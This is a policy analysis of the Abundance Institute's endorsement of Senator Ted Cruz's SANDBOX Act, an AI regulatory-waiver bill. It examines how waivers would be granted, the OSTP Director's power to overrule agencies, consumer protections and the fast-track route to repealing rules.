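# The Abundance Institute's endorsement of Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act

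## What the Abundance Institute endorsed, and why

The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, endorsed both the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) and the Cruz framework, a five-part outline for further legislation on artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 10 September 2025 and published it together with the framework. The bill would let a company apply for a waiver to disregard a specific federal rule, or follow a modified version, while it tests or temporarily offers a product that uses AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the program.

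The bill's name plays on the term "regulatory sandbox," a program in which a firm may test a product under supervision for a limited time with some rules lifted. The Cato Institute's *AI sandbox* describes this as relief from enforcement in return for oversight, and the tests should also yield evidence about which rules need reform. Britain started a sandbox for financial technology in 2016. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Wyoming and Arizona opened the first American sandboxes in 2019, and Utah opened one to all industries in 2021. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) lists AI sandboxes running or in preparation in Spain, Brazil, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Utah and Texas, among other places.

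### The Institute

Chris Koopman, who trained as a lawyer, founded the Abundance Institute and is its chief executive. *Christopher Koopman*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, lists his earlier jobs as executive director of that center and, before that, head of the technology policy program at the Mercatus Center. *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, a University of Utah article about the university's new affiliation with the Institute, reports a staff of 12 and an initial focus on AI and energy. Koopman told the university that the Institute speaks for businesses and innovators "that don't exist yet". In a November 2024 preview of its website, the Institute blamed fear for holding back new technologies and said it aimed to shape policy before they become mainstream. A search found no reliable source on the Institute's funders.

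Koopman's model is the World Wide Web of the early 1990s, which, according to the university, took off because it was free and unregulated. In a 2024 op-ed with former senator Phil Gramm, Cruz similarly credited President Clinton's hands-off approach to the early internet with extraordinary economic growth. Kraus grants that this argument carries weight but points out that federal policy in the Clinton years was not uniformly hands-off. The Justice Department sued Microsoft under antitrust law, and Congress passed privacy requirements to protect children online.

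### The launch

Cruz chairs the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, so he has more say than most senators over which AI bills advance. Kraus calculated that about 37 percent of the Senate's AI bills in this Congress had fallen under Cruz's committee, compared with 16 percent for the next most active committee. Cruz also led the Take It Down Act, a law against sexually explicit deepfakes, through Congress.

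Cruz released the bill and the framework on the morning of a hearing about the administration's AI Action Plan, where Michael Kratsios, the Director of OSTP, was the witness. Kratsios had an unusual stake in the bill because it would have the Director receive the applications and decide appeals. When Cruz asked him about it, he said he would support the approach, as Hendrix and Lennett (2025) reported in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* (2025) reports that he recommended sandboxes for early product development to guard against "balkanized rulemaking that chokes product adoption". His answer to Cruz committed him to the general idea, but it would be a stretch to read it as approval of all 41 pages.

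The White House published the AI Action Plan, which called for AI sandboxes, on 23 July 2025. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, describes that recommendation as encouraging federal agencies to use such programs. Cruz's bill would gather the work into one program under OSTP. In his opening remarks, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, Cruz said a statute was needed because the executive branch could go only so far without Congress.

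In June 2026, nine months after the launch, the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), still showed no cosponsors and no action by Congress after the bill's introduction.

### The Institute's statement

The Senate Commerce Committee collected supporters' comments in *WTAS* ("what they are saying"). The Institute makes four claims for the bill in its comment, which is four sentences and about sixty words long.

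The Institute's first argument was that AI will define the next century, that America must lead, and that the SANDBOX Act is the kind of policy that will keep it in front. The Institute did not explain how falling behind would do harm, but Cruz did. He argued that if China wins the AI race, its government's habits of surveillance and coercion will spread with its technology. Kraus accepts that deregulation can sometimes speed AI development and that leadership in AI could benefit national security, but he doubts that removing rules is the only way to lead. He cites the CHIPS Act, a complicated statute, and Senator Tom Cotton's proposal to require location tracking in advanced chips so that export controls are easier to enforce. Both add rules, and Kraus argues that both could strengthen the American position.

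The Institute also wrote that the bill would let innovators "test, build, and scale" without regulation strangling them. Scaling is a larger promise than testing, and it depends on renewals, because a waiver would last two years and a company could renew it up to a total of ten. The Institute didn't name any rules it had in mind, but Kraus reports several that other organizations named in response to an OSTP request for examples. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also endorsed the bill, wanted to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they turned down a credit application, which is hard to do with an opaque model. Business Roundtable asked the Federal Reserve to ensure that 2011 guidance on risk in banks' quantitative models would not apply to generative AI. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed to transport rules that assume a human is operating the vehicle.

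These examples make the complaint concrete, but they show that "red tape" covers quite different kinds of rules. A rule that presumes a human driver does not fit a driverless car. The duty to explain a credit denial does fit an AI lender, though the lender finds it costly, and the person who was refused credit may still want the explanation. Kraus adds that the administration had already removed some of the policies a sandbox might have covered. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in his first week, and within a month the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had removed AI guidance from their websites.

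The third and most specific claim is that the bill "flips the burden onto regulators", but the Institute did not say which burden. It may have meant the procedural burden, since OSTP could treat an agency's silence after 90 days as consent, and a company could appeal a refusal. If it meant the burden of proof, the claim is weaker, because an applicant would have to show how the benefits of its product outweigh the risks before any agency had to answer.

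Last, the Institute wrote that the bill creates "real pathways for permanent reforms". This must refer to the yearly list of rules that the Director would send to Congress for fast-track repeal or amendment. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, made the same point when it called the bill "rescissions for regulations".

The Institute's statement concerns the bill and does not mention the framework. The evidence that it also supports the framework comes from the Senate Commerce Committee, which introduced the collected comments as support for both and included the Institute among the 25 names on its *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework and the SANDBOX Act*. It is unclear what supporting the framework commits anyone to. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* notes that the framework is not a formal bill, and Digital Liberty's *Senator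 Cruz Leads on AI* describes everything in it apart from the sandbox as broad principles, with legislation to follow.

Searches turned up no detailed piece about the bill from the Institute or in the newsletter of Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy. Another endorser, the Alliance for the Future, published a full argument for both the bill and the framework, *Pass the SANDBOX Act, Embrace the Framework*. The best source for the Institute's reasoning at any length is a document that predates the bill by six months.

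### The March 2025 proposal

Early in 2025 the government asked the public for ideas for the AI Action Plan. Chilson replied on 14 March with Josh T. Smith, the Institute's energy policy lead. Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist. His earlier posts include acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission and a fellowship at Stand Together and the Charles Koch Institute (International Center for Law & Economics, *Neil Chilson*). *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith, 2025) carries the Institute's name at the top, followed by a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and "do not necessarily reflect those of the Abundance Institute". It is good evidence of how Chilson, as the Institute's head of AI policy, thinks about sandboxes, but weaker evidence of why the Institute endorsed the SANDBOX Act, which did not yet exist when the comment was written.

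The argument for a sandbox starts with Chilson and Smith's claim that AI is a general-purpose technology that touches every industry, so nearly every federal agency has a "jurisdictional hook" to regulate it. A company with one product may therefore face several regulators, none of them responsible for their combined effect. Chilson and Smith proposed that the White House constrain, channel and coordinate the agencies.

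Chilson and Smith proposed to do this partly by executive order. The Vice President would lead on AI policy, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House unit that reviews agency rules, would weigh the costs and benefits of every proposed federal AI regulation. The office would consider, among other things, whether the rule significantly reduces a risk for which there is evidence, which useful applications it would delay or prevent, and whether a voluntary standard could do as well. They wanted regulators to justify a rule before imposing it, which partly explains the burden that the Institute later spoke of flipping. A waiver program, by contrast, deals with rules that are already in force.

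The other part of the remedy was a federal interagency sandbox for industries under federal regulation. It would have five functions:

1. Coordinate the agencies, by identifying which ones take part and giving them clear processes and standard agreements.
2. Admit and monitor participants, with criteria for entry and procedures for leaving.
3. Maintain shared resources, such as a store of template agreements. Access to some federal data sets could depend on taking part.
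4. Catalyze "regulatory mitigation", by matching companies with the relevant agencies and helping the two sides reach time-limited agreements on how the rules would apply.
5. Recommend changes in the law, to agencies and to Congress, on the basis of what the sandbox had taught.

In a footnote, Chilson and Smith acknowledged that their sandbox was modeled on a Utah program with a similar purpose, in which the state's AI Learning Laboratory administers mitigation agreements under the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024. They also referred readers to model legislation from the American Legislative Exchange Council and to a collection of sandbox designs by the Libertas Institute, which later appeared on Cruz's list of supporters. Digital Liberty traces the SANDBOX Act to similar Utah legislation. This shared origin is enough to explain why the proposal and the bill look alike, and there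 is no sign that Cruz drew on the Institute's text. His committee described the Action Plan's call for a sandbox as an echo of a call Cruz had made earlier.

Despite the resemblance, the bill the Institute endorsed in September differs from the March proposal. Under the proposal, the sandbox staff would act as a "pro-innovation advocate" to the agencies, but the agreements would be between the company and its regulator. Chilson and Smith did not propose letting anyone in the White House grant relief after an agency had refused it, a power the bill would give the Director. The fifth function they proposed was to recommend changes that would streamline development "or fill gaps in legal protections", so a test might show that the law needed additions as well as repeals. The Institute's September statement does not mention such gaps.

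### The other endorsers

The committee lists 25 supporters, including five technology companies (Arm, Dell, Meta, Microsoft and Moveworks) and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. About nine are trade associations or business coalitions, such as the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and NetChoice. Another eight or so are policy and advocacy groups, most of them with free-market or conservative leanings, including the Abundance Institute, Americans for Prosperity, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance and the Libertas Institute. The remaining two are Carnegie Mellon, the only university, and the Coalition for Health AI, which works on AI in medicine.

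The advocacy groups tended to praise the bill without reservation, sometimes for things it would not do. The Alliance for the Future credited it with helping to avoid a patchwork of state laws, though, as Kraus notes, the program could not rescind state laws. Among the companies, Arm explicitly supported the bill and said a transparent waiver process would reduce uncertainty.

Microsoft was much more careful. It appreciated Cruz's leadership and looked forward to "working with the Senate Commerce Committee on the Sandbox Act", wording that left it free to seek major changes to the bill. Meta liked the proposal's broad scope, which it said could open the program to many kinds of business, but it also ended by looking forward to further discussion. The Chamber of Commerce spoke of the value that sandboxes "can offer" and reserved its firmest support for a "well-designed national framework"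 that would also address nefarious uses of AI. The Business Software Alliance thanked Cruz for speeding up "consideration of the value of AI sandboxes". The committee printed that comment among the statements of support, but the Alliance is not one of the 25 organizations on its list.

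## How a company would get a waiver, and who would decide

Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a company would apply to the Director of OSTP for a waiver. The agency that enforces the rule would answer first, but the Director could grant the waiver even if the agency refused. Most of the dispute over the bill concerns this power to overrule agencies, but how much the power matters depends on which rules could be waived.

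### What a waiver could cover

A company could ask for relief from any "covered provision". The bill takes the core of this term's definition from the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law under which Congress can overturn agency rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* describes that law's definition of a rule as broad, though the U.S. Code excludes rules about particular parties (such as an approval of one company's rates), an agency's management of its own staff, and internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. Cruz's bill adds guidance, bulletins and published answers to frequently asked questions. It also covers rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write.

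A waiver would not cover statutes, as Kraus points out. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 labor, consumer, environmental and other groups, therefore overstated the bill's scope when it told congressional leaders that the bill could arguably apply to "any law or regulation" that binds an AI company.

Still, the exclusion protects some laws much better than others. A duty that Congress wrote into the statute survives a waiver, but if Congress left the substance of a law to an agency, a waiver could remove nearly everything. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), for example, forbids websites from collecting children's personal information in ways that violate the regulations of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Without those regulations, little would remain to enforce. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against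 the power of large technology companies, warned that the bill could negate COPPA, which is roughly true for a company that obtained a waiver of the regulations.

Almost any business could apply. It would need to fall under federal jurisdiction and have an American base, or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing its agreement. The bill has no size limit, and the product need not be new. The product, "business model or production method" would only have to use AI "in whole or in part". A factory that uses AI to plan its shifts would qualify as readily as an AI laboratory. It would have to explain why it needed relief, but the rule in question would not have to be about AI or hinder the use of AI.

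J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the Revolving Door Project that sandboxes are usually for "very specific niche regulations". Utah's sandbox is an exception because it covers all industries, but Utah can waive only state rules.

### From application to agreement

In its application, a company would have to describe at least one benefit from a list that includes consumer benefits, new jobs and progress in AI. The list also includes the "operational efficiency" of the applicant's own business, so a company could meet this requirement by showing that the waiver would save it money.

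The company would then explain why the benefits outweigh the risks and how it would reduce those risks. The bill names three kinds of risk: harm to health and safety, "economic damage", and unfair or deceptive trade practices. It defines economic damage narrowly, as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. The list omits lost privacy and discrimination, though some cases might count as unfair practices.

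The Director would have 14 days to forward a completed application to every agency with authority over the rule. Each agency would have 90 days to decide and could request one 30-day extension. It would have to consult the private sector and technical experts but, as the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards objected, would have no duty to consult the people the product might harm. An agency could still consult them, but the deadline would leave little time.

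An agency that refused a waiver would have to explain how it could cause harm, how likely the harm was, and why the agency could not approve part of the request or fix the problem with conditions. It would also have to supply the information behind those reasons. To approve a waiver, the agency would only have to describe the risks and the protections. If the agency recommended changes, the company would have 60 days to make them, and the agency would then have up to 60 more days to review the request again.

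If an agency missed its deadline, the Director "shall presume" that it did not object and "may proceed with the application". Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* calls this an automatic waiver. That is an overstatement, because the Director could still decline to proceed, and no waiver would take effect until the company signed a written agreement with the Director and the head of the agency. The Coalition's statement that OSTP could "move ahead" is closer to the text.

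The agreement is supposed to contain terms that reduce the risks identified in the agency's record of its decision. But an agency that never answered would leave no record, so the main source for those terms would be the company's own account of the risks. The Coalition's complaint that applicants would "drive risk assessments" is therefore strongest when the agency does not reply.

An agency's silence also doesn't reliably mean that it consents. Richards (2025), writing to OSTP for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reported that many agencies lack the expertise and staff to evaluate AI systems promptly. The Chamber supports the bill, but its evidence suggests that an understaffed agency could miss the deadline on an application it would have refused.

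A company denied a waiver could appeal to the Director, who would have 60 days to rule. The Director would decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses the concerns" in the agency's record and would have to explain the decision in writing. As Public Citizen says, this would let the Director override any agency. The bill has no exception for independent commissions, so OSTP could overrule the FTC, as the Tech Oversight Project says.

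The Director's ruling on an appeal would have to address the agency's stated concerns, but the Director could rule without going back to the agency. It is unclear whether a court could review that ruling. The bill lists four acts that courts may treat as final and therefore review, including the agency's original decision and the revocation of a waiver. The Director's ruling is not clearly among them, though a court might still hear a challenge under general administrative law.

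The last step is a written agreement, which the agency head would have to join even if the Director had overruled the agency. The bill has no provision for an agency head who refuses to sign.

### Applications by the Director

The Director could also apply for a waiver without a company's involvement. The Director would only need to think that the waiver would advance the development, deployment or use of AI in the United States. Companies would have to supply the detailed account of benefits and risks, but it is not clear that the Director would.

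The agency would review the Director's application as it would any other. If it refused, the Director would write a statement answering its concerns and then, as Kraus notes, decide whether the answer was good enough. This appears deliberate, since the provision on publishing these waivers expressly covers a "Director-submitted application" that the Director grants on appeal.

The Director would publish such a waiver in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone could then apply to use it by entering into an agreement. This offers some protection against favoritism, because a company's competitors could ask for the same relief. But it would also let the White House nearly suspend a rule for a whole industry without the public comment that normally precedes a repeal.

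### An example: explaining a credit denial

Suppose the program is running and a lender wants to use a credit model whose decisions it cannot easily explain. On 1 March, it files a complete application for relief from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that requires lenders to tell people why they were turned down. In the table, everyone takes all the time available, except that the lender appeals after 20 days, since the bill sets no deadline for appeals.

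| Step | CFPB takes the extension, then refuses | CFPB does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Director forwards the application | 15 March | 15 March |
| CFPB's time runs out | 13 July | 13 June |
| Lender appeals | 2 August | No appeal needed |
| Director grants the waiver | 1 October | 14 June, if the Director chooses to proceed |
| Director supplies the written agreement | 15 November | 29 July |

A contested waiver would take about eight and a half months, and an unanswered one about five. Many banks have a second regulator that enforces the same rule, and the bill does not settle what happens if the two regulators disagree.

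The waiver would give the lender less relief than it might expect, because much of the duty is in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself. The Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires a lender to notify applicants of its decision within 30 days and entitles anyone it turns down to the "specific reasons". The Director could not waive either requirement.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and citing internal standards or a failing score is not enough. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to match the factors the system actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

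A waiver could remove all of that detail. The lender could then argue that "your score was too low" is a specific reason, and a court would have to decide whether the statute alone rules out that argument.

The lender would also give up the leeway it has under the commentary. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can simply give "length of residence" as a reason. The commentary also approves two methods of identifying the main reasons and accepts any other that gives substantially similar results. A lender with a hard-to-explain model might do better to ask for a modification, under which the CFPB would accept a new method and leave the rest of the rule in place.

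The CFPB might struggle to fit its objection into the bill's categories of risk. A person who never learns why a lender refused them has suffered no bodily injury or physical damage to property. The CFPB could argue that withholding the reason is unfair or deceptive. It could also include other risks in its record, because the bill's list for the record is open-ended, but only the three named kinds are weighed against the benefits.

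The Chamber of Commerce's letter attributes the requirement to the Act and asks for an "explainability safe harbor" that would let lenders use such models under internal controls. The SANDBOX Act could not excuse a lender from that requirement, but it would help more with other items on the Chamber's list. Federal guidance on risk in banks' models, which Richards calls "de facto regulation", is clearly a covered provision. So are federal vehicle standards that require manual controls in driverless cars.

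### Does the bill flip the burden?

According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the Institute said the bill "flips the burden onto regulators". This is true of both delay and paperwork. At present, if an agency ignores a request for relief, the rule stays in force and the company bears the consequences. Under the bill, an agency that did nothing could lose control of the outcome. An agency would also have to explain a refusal more fully than an approval.

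In an ordinary application, the burden of proof would stay with the company, even on appeal, where it would have to answer the agency's objections. The bill does not require an agency to grant a waiver when the evidence is evenly balanced, or even when the benefits outweigh the risks. The burden shifts much further toward the agency when the Director applies, because the Director needs only an opinion to begin and would also judge the agency's reasons for refusing.

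The sandbox that Chilson and Smith proposed in March 2025 would have shifted less power away from regulators than the SANDBOX Act, because it left the decision with them and did not treat their silence as consent. Under the Act, the Director of OSTP could advise companies on which rules to target and help them complete the application, as the staff of the earlier sandbox could have. But the Director would also hear appeals, so a company turned down by an agency could appeal to the same office that had advised it.

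Chilson and Smith had no general objection to White House control, since they wanted the White House to review new AI rules. But that review would apply to everyone a rule covered, which makes it a different kind of power from excusing one company against the judgment of the agency that enforces the rule.

### The dispute over the Director's power

The R Street Institute, which favors the bill, argues that agencies write rules and then forget them. It cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. An old rule can still be good, and the survey does not show how many of them hold back AI. R Street's better argument is that policy, like a market, can improve by trial and error. It quotes Phil Weiser, later Colorado's attorney general, who wanted agencies to try new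 approaches so that legislators could see the results before deciding what to keep.

The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* argues that Cruz's plan would let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) write a temporary rule for one medical device, which is easier to defend politically than new rules for the whole industry. For example, a device that reads images of the heart could improve with every patient's data, but its maker may need FDA approval even for minor adjustments. How much a temporary rule would help depends, as it did for the lender, on how much of the approval requirement is in the statute.

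These are good arguments for a sandbox, but they do not show that the White House should be able to overrule an agency. R Street describes OSTP as coordinating with the agencies and does not discuss the appeal. The Reason Foundation comes closer to justifying an override, saying it is unclear how willing agencies will be to consider waivers. The Chamber's letter gives some reason to doubt their willingness. Agencies can already grant waivers for new technologies, and Richards reports that they rarely do so for AI. If that is right, a purely voluntary program might achieve little.

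The Tech Oversight Project sees the appeal as an opening for political favors, with one set of rules for executives who donate to President Trump and another for start-ups. Nothing in the bill makes donations relevant, but it has few safeguards against such favors. An applicant would have to disclose its senior managers' criminal convictions but not its political donations or lobbying, and the bill adds no new conflict-of-interest rules for the Director. The Director would have to name every successful applicant in a yearly report to Congress and include the application materials, which would create a public record, but for most company waivers that report would come after the decision.

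*The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, by Goodwin, policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, places the bill in a longer history of White House control. Goodwin argues that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) has long served business interests through its review of agency rules, but usually by helping a whole industry at once. Relief for one company at a time creates a new temptation, because a business might, for example, give money to a presidential library expecting a waiver later.

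His evidence comes from other programs. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt facilities from toxic pollution standards in limited circumstances, and Trump officials set up an email address to solicit requests. Trump also exempted Pfizer from a tariff on imported drugs after the company agreed to charge state Medicaid programs less. These cases show how one administration has used its discretion, and OSTP might not use this bill the same way. But the program would run for 12 years, longer than any one president can serve, so supporters who trust the current Director would also be giving the power to a successor they might not trust.

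Goodwin more usefully compares the SANDBOX Act with older waiver laws, such as those for the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Railroad Administration. Those laws leave the decision to the head of the agency and give the public some chance to see or comment on it. Under the SANDBOX Act, the public could comment on the Director's general criteria for judging risk but would have no right to comment on a particular application. When Goodwin describes "nearly limitless exemptions", he leaves out the agency's first review and the protection for statutes, but he is right about who decides any case that reaches an appeal.

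Some of the most practical criticism comes from the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which supports sandboxes. Its paper *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2025) objects that OSTP is not a regulator and lacks the expertise of bodies such as the FDA. It also argues that a sandbox should teach regulators how to improve their rules for everyone. The bill's purpose clause lists AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, but does not mention better rules. Nabil warns that if only companies in the program get relief, the waiver becomes a privilege over their competitors. He is wrong that a waiver could last 12 years, since the limit is ten, but his objection does not depend on the difference.

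He proposes separate sandboxes, each run by the regulators who know the industry. The FDA could run one for medical devices, and several agencies could share one for finance. He also wants public criteria for choosing participants. The bill requires public criteria for assessing risk but has none for deciding which of two safe applicants would teach regulators more.

Experience suggests that a sandbox's design affects how many companies it admits. At least ten states created sandboxes for financial technology, and several had admitted no companies by late 2021, while Britain's had admitted more than 100 and Hong Kong's more than 200. Leaving sandboxes to agencies also means that a new administration can reverse them, as Nabil's history of the CFPB illustrates. The bureau ran a program that the lender in the example might have used, dropped it in 2022 under President Biden, and announced its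 return in 2025 under President Trump.

Congress could make such programs last by statute without giving the White House the final decision. It could keep the SANDBOX Act's deadlines and requirement for written reasons but remove the appeal to the Director. A company refused on weak grounds could still challenge the agency's decision in court, as the bill already allows.

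## Consumer protection during a waiver, and the route to permanent repeal

Under the Senate text, once a company had signed its agreement, federal agencies could not enforce the waived rules against it, civilly or criminally, and it would not need any license those rules required. The bill bars agencies from pursuing penalties as well as from filing new cases, with no exception for older violations. A company already facing a fine might therefore argue that a waiver stopped the case.

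The relief would last only while the company kept to its agreement. If the company broke it, an agency could resume enforcing the rule, and the bill does not clearly require the agency to wait for the Director to declare a breach.

### What the law would still require

Cruz told the September hearing that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass". In prepared remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he added that people who use AI must follow "the same laws as everyone else". That is true of every law outside the waiver, including the contract, negligence and copyright law he mentioned, but not of the waived rule, because a waiver excuses its holder from a rule that still binds competitors. Cruz also said that conduct illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI. But if two companies sold similar products and only one used AI, only that one could apply for a waiver.

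Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages (compensation for a provable loss) or for an equitable remedy, such as a court order to stop a practice. Some consumer laws also provide fixed or punitive damages because losses can be hard to prove. The bill does not expressly protect these damages, but they should survive where a statute provides them because a waiver cannot change a statute.

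The right to sue does not protect consumers under federal rules that only the government can enforce. Patients, for example, cannot sue under the federal health privacy rules known as HIPAA. If a hospital obtained a waiver of those rules and its chatbot then leaked a patient's records, the patient would have to rely on state law.

In The American Prospect's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* (2025), Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, uses several examples to show the bill's reach. HIPAA is a good one because much of its protection is in regulations. Two others are wrong as stated. Gyauch-Lewis writes that Elon Musk's company xAI, which ran methane turbines without a permit at its Memphis data center, could request a waiver of the Clean Air Act, and that a maker of hiring software could escape Title VII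 of the Civil Rights Act. Both laws are statutes, so a waiver could apply only to the regulations and guidance issued under them.

The Memphis case still shows a weakness in the bill, which expressly preserves only consumers' claims. People who breathe a data center's exhaust are not usually its customers. Neighbors could still sue under the Clean Air Act itself, but might find it harder to prove a violation if the limit they relied on came from a waived regulation.

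J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told Gyauch-Lewis that companies with a federal waiver would also claim that state law no longer applied to them. They would have a weak case, because the bill disclaims any effect on laws outside the waiver. The claim would be harder to settle if the state law merely required compliance with the waived federal rule.

### The risks that count

An agency would weigh three kinds of risk against a product's benefits. The first is a risk "likely to cause" death, bodily harm or a substantial adverse effect on someone's health, including that of an unborn child. It covers workers and bystanders as well as customers. But many safety rules guard against rare but severe accidents, and a company could argue that a very small chance of a fatal crash does not meet the "likely to cause" standard.

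Economic damage means only physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, so the risk that a delivery robot runs over a bicycle would count, but the risk that an investment program loses a customer's savings would not.

Financial losses could count under the third heading, unfair or deceptive trade practices, which the bill defines by reference to the Federal Trade Commission Act and two of the commission's policy statements. Under the 1980 statement, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. A hidden fee could meet that test, but software that made bad investments without misleading its users probably would not.

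### Duties during the waiver

Before offering its product to consumers, a company would have to post a notice on a website or by "similar public means". In the notice, the company would identify itself, describe its part in the program and warn, where applicable, that the product was still in testing and might not work as intended. It would also tell consumers that it could still be sued, that the product might become unavailable, and that they could complain to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office. The company would not have to name the waived rules or show the notice to buyers at the point of sale.

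The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards made this notice a main target of its criticism in a letter to congressional leaders on 9 December 2025. Dozens of groups signed the letter, from the United Steelworkers to the Writers Guild of America West. It describes the notice as the only consumer protection the bill would require, omitting the reporting duties and any terms in the agreement. But the notice would do little for a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, or for a job applicant who did not know that software had screened the application. The warning about specific risks would come from the agency's record of its decision, so there might be no such warning if the agency missed its deadline. Nabil, of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, also criticizes the bill's reliance on disclosure.

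A company would have 72 hours to report to the Director and the relevant agencies any incident that harmed a consumer's health and safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive practice. The deadline is strict because the 72 hours would start when the incident occurred, not when the company learned of it. But the reporting duty is narrower than the definition of risk. It would not cover a factory worker injured by an AI-controlled machine, since the worker is not a consumer, though ordinary workplace reporting rules would still apply unless the company had those waived too.

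The Director would also receive regular reports on the number of consumers, the risks (including unexpected ones), the harm done and the benefits. The first would be due 40 days into the waiver, the second 30 days after its halfway point and the third 30 days before it expired. After that, the bill appears to require only one report for each two-year renewal, for a total of seven in ten years. The company would have to keep all its records on the program and show them to the Director on request. The agency that enforces the waived rule would have a right to see them only if the agreement provided one.

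These duties protect consumers only if someone reads the reports and acts on them. The Cato Institute, which is sympathetic to the bill, points out that sandboxes need a lot of staff and that this one comes with no money for OSTP or the agencies.

If the Director found that a company had broken its agreement, the company would get 30 days to correct the problem, and the Director could allow further 30-day periods. After that, the Director could revoke the waiver but would not have to. Breach is the only ground for revocation in the bill. If a product proved dangerous in an unforeseen way but the company had kept to its agreement, the Director would have no express power to end the waiver early. A careful agency could address this by insisting that the agreement require the company to stop in such a case.

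### From two years to ten

A company could ask to renew its two-year waiver up to four times. The Director "shall grant" each request unless relevant information or circumstances had materially changed, or the company was in breach and could not correct it. New evidence of danger could count as a material change, and the company would then have to submit a new or amended application. Otherwise the agency would have no say in the renewal. The company would not have to show that the product had delivered the promised benefits or that the government still had anything to learn from the test.

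The Director would have little time to look for such changes before the first renewal. The company could request renewal as late as 30 days before the waiver expired, which is also when its last report on the initial period would be due.

The Coalition argues that ten years is far more than a pilot project could need. Nabil cites law professor Hilary Allen's finding that most financial technology sandboxes limit tests to between six months and two years, and he would allow one to two years, with room to adjust by several months. Cato worries that a president could give a favored firm a decade of special treatment, and that the firm's advantage might grow so large that rivals would have to join the program to survive.

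There is a case for allowing more than two years. A company that builds a fleet of vehicles around a waiver may need longer to recover its costs, and shutting down a safe service while the government was changing the rule would be wasteful. But this supports renewing a waiver when a rule change is under way, and the bill doesn't make that a condition of renewal.

The program would end 12 years after the Director established it. The bill has no provision for waivers still running on that date. If they ended with the program, only companies that obtained a waiver in the first two years could use it for the full ten years.

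### How Congress could make the relief permanent

Section 703 of the bill contains what the Abundance Institute called "real pathways for permanent reforms". Each year, by the first day after 1 May on which both chambers are in session, the Director would send Congress a "special message" recommending rules to repeal or amend. White writes in *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership with sandbox* that Congress could then "make successful waivers or modifications permanent".

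The Director's message to Congress would have to list the rules that companies have shown they can operate safely without, and any others the Director thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason", with a brief rationale. This second group could include rules that no company had ever tested a product without. The first message could be due before the program opened, because the Director would have a year to set up the program and the bill has no later start date for the messages.

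The fast track may not apply to these extra rules, because it covers rules identified under the paragraph on safe operation, and the "for any reason" list is in the next paragraph. This section is carelessly drafted in other places too. It refers to a program under "section 5107(b)", though section 702 creates the program. It also requires the Director to explain why Congress should repeal or amend every rule that companies asked to have waived, even if their applications failed.

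After the message arrived, the process would run as follows:

1. Any member of either chamber could introduce a joint resolution of approval, which would list some or all of the recommended rules and immediately repeal or amend them.
2. The committee would have 10 legislative days to report the resolution. After that, the resolution would leave the committee automatically.
3. The House would vote without debate on whether to take it up, then debate it for two hours before a final vote.
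4. In the Senate, any senator could move to take it up, and the Senate would vote on that motion without debate.
5. Both chambers would have to finish within 60 legislative days of receiving the message. These are days on which a chamber sits, so the window would normally last several months. The president would then sign or veto the resolution, like any other.

Supporters and critics both describe this as a way around the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill unless 60 vote to end debate. Kraus writes that the resolution would need only a majority in each chamber. Gyauch-Lewis thinks a filibuster is unlikely, partly because the bill provides no time for debate in the Senate.

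That omission probably has the opposite effect. Senate debate has no limit unless a rule or law sets one. The Congressional Review Act limits it to 10 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*. Section 703 rules out debate on the motion to take up the resolution but sets no limit for the resolution itself, so opponents could apparently prolong debate until 60 senators voted to end it.

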